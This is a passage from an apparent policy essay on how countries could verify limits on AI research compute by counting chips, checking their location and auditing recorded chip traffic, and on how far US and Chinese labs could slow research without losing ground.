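The simplest way to account for chips is to count them in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Countries could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Future chips might report their location by responding to a signal from a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough response proves that the chip is near that place.

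Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because neither country will trust the other's hardware or reveal the contents of its own models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between chips. The operator would commit to a record of what it had run, and inspectors would check random samples of that record in a room with no outside connections. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the checks can't detect work on chips the inspectors don't know about.

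If research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, a cap slows honest research less than one might hope, but a small number of hidden chips is also more useful to a cheater. With an elasticity of 0.5, a secret site with a tenth of a lab's research compute could still progress almost a third as fast as the lab did. With an elasticity of 1, it would progress only a tenth as fast. If the elasticity is low, inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all the chips.

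The two governments can start talking before any of this equipment is perfect. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that they use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, an urgent agreement might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because nobody could tell what the chips were being used for. That would cost far more than a cap, so leaders might refuse it.

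### Who can afford to slow down, and by how much

A single American lab can slow down for a few weeks without falling far behind. Anthropic's postponed run and 14-day wait together probably delayed it by less than a month, and OpenAI stayed competitive through two short pauses. But running at half speed for a year would leave a lab six months behind where it would otherwise have been, which is more than the usual gap between the leading American labs. A lab could accept that only if a law or a verified agreement slowed its main rivals too.

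The leading American labs could accept a much larger slowdown if they all slowed down together. Gaining the extra year Amodei wants would require roughly half speed. With an elasticity of 0.5, that means cutting research compute to a quarter of its current level, for example from 50% of total compute to about 12%. With an elasticity of 1, it means cutting research compute in half. The labs would keep most of their revenue because the chips could serve customers instead, but regulators would have to lower the permitted research percentage as the labs bought more chips.

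Parrack argues that the United States can limit its research compute without falling behind China because its main advantage is in compute, of which it has about nine times as much. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could then cut its research compute by about 70% and still match the Chinese lab's pace. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

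These figures are probably too optimistic. If American labs do research nearly twice as fast, their lead should have grown steadily, but it had hardly grown by mid-2026. The most likely explanation is that Chinese labs copy American ones. Copying would slow down if American labs did, but it would still let Chinese labs close the remaining lead. China could also pool its chips in one project. If five American labs shared all American compute equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China, but much of that compute belongs to companies that don't build frontier models.

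The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, and that the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone. It therefore seems that American labs could work at half speed for a year and keep their lead, since they would lose only about six months of progress. Two years at half speed would use up the whole lead. Even a one-year slowdown depends on export controls holding, security good enough to stop China from stealing the latest models, and American labs noticing a Chinese challenger early enough to speed up again.

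If only Chinese labs slowed down, the world would gain little time, because the American labs ahead of them would continue. But Chinese labs could match an American slowdown without falling further behind, and a shortage of chips may force some of them to slow down anyway. If both countries could verify a limit, they could keep it for years, because neither would be giving up its position to the other. Counting chips and testing the recording devices could begin now, while labs in both countries are still running at full speed.
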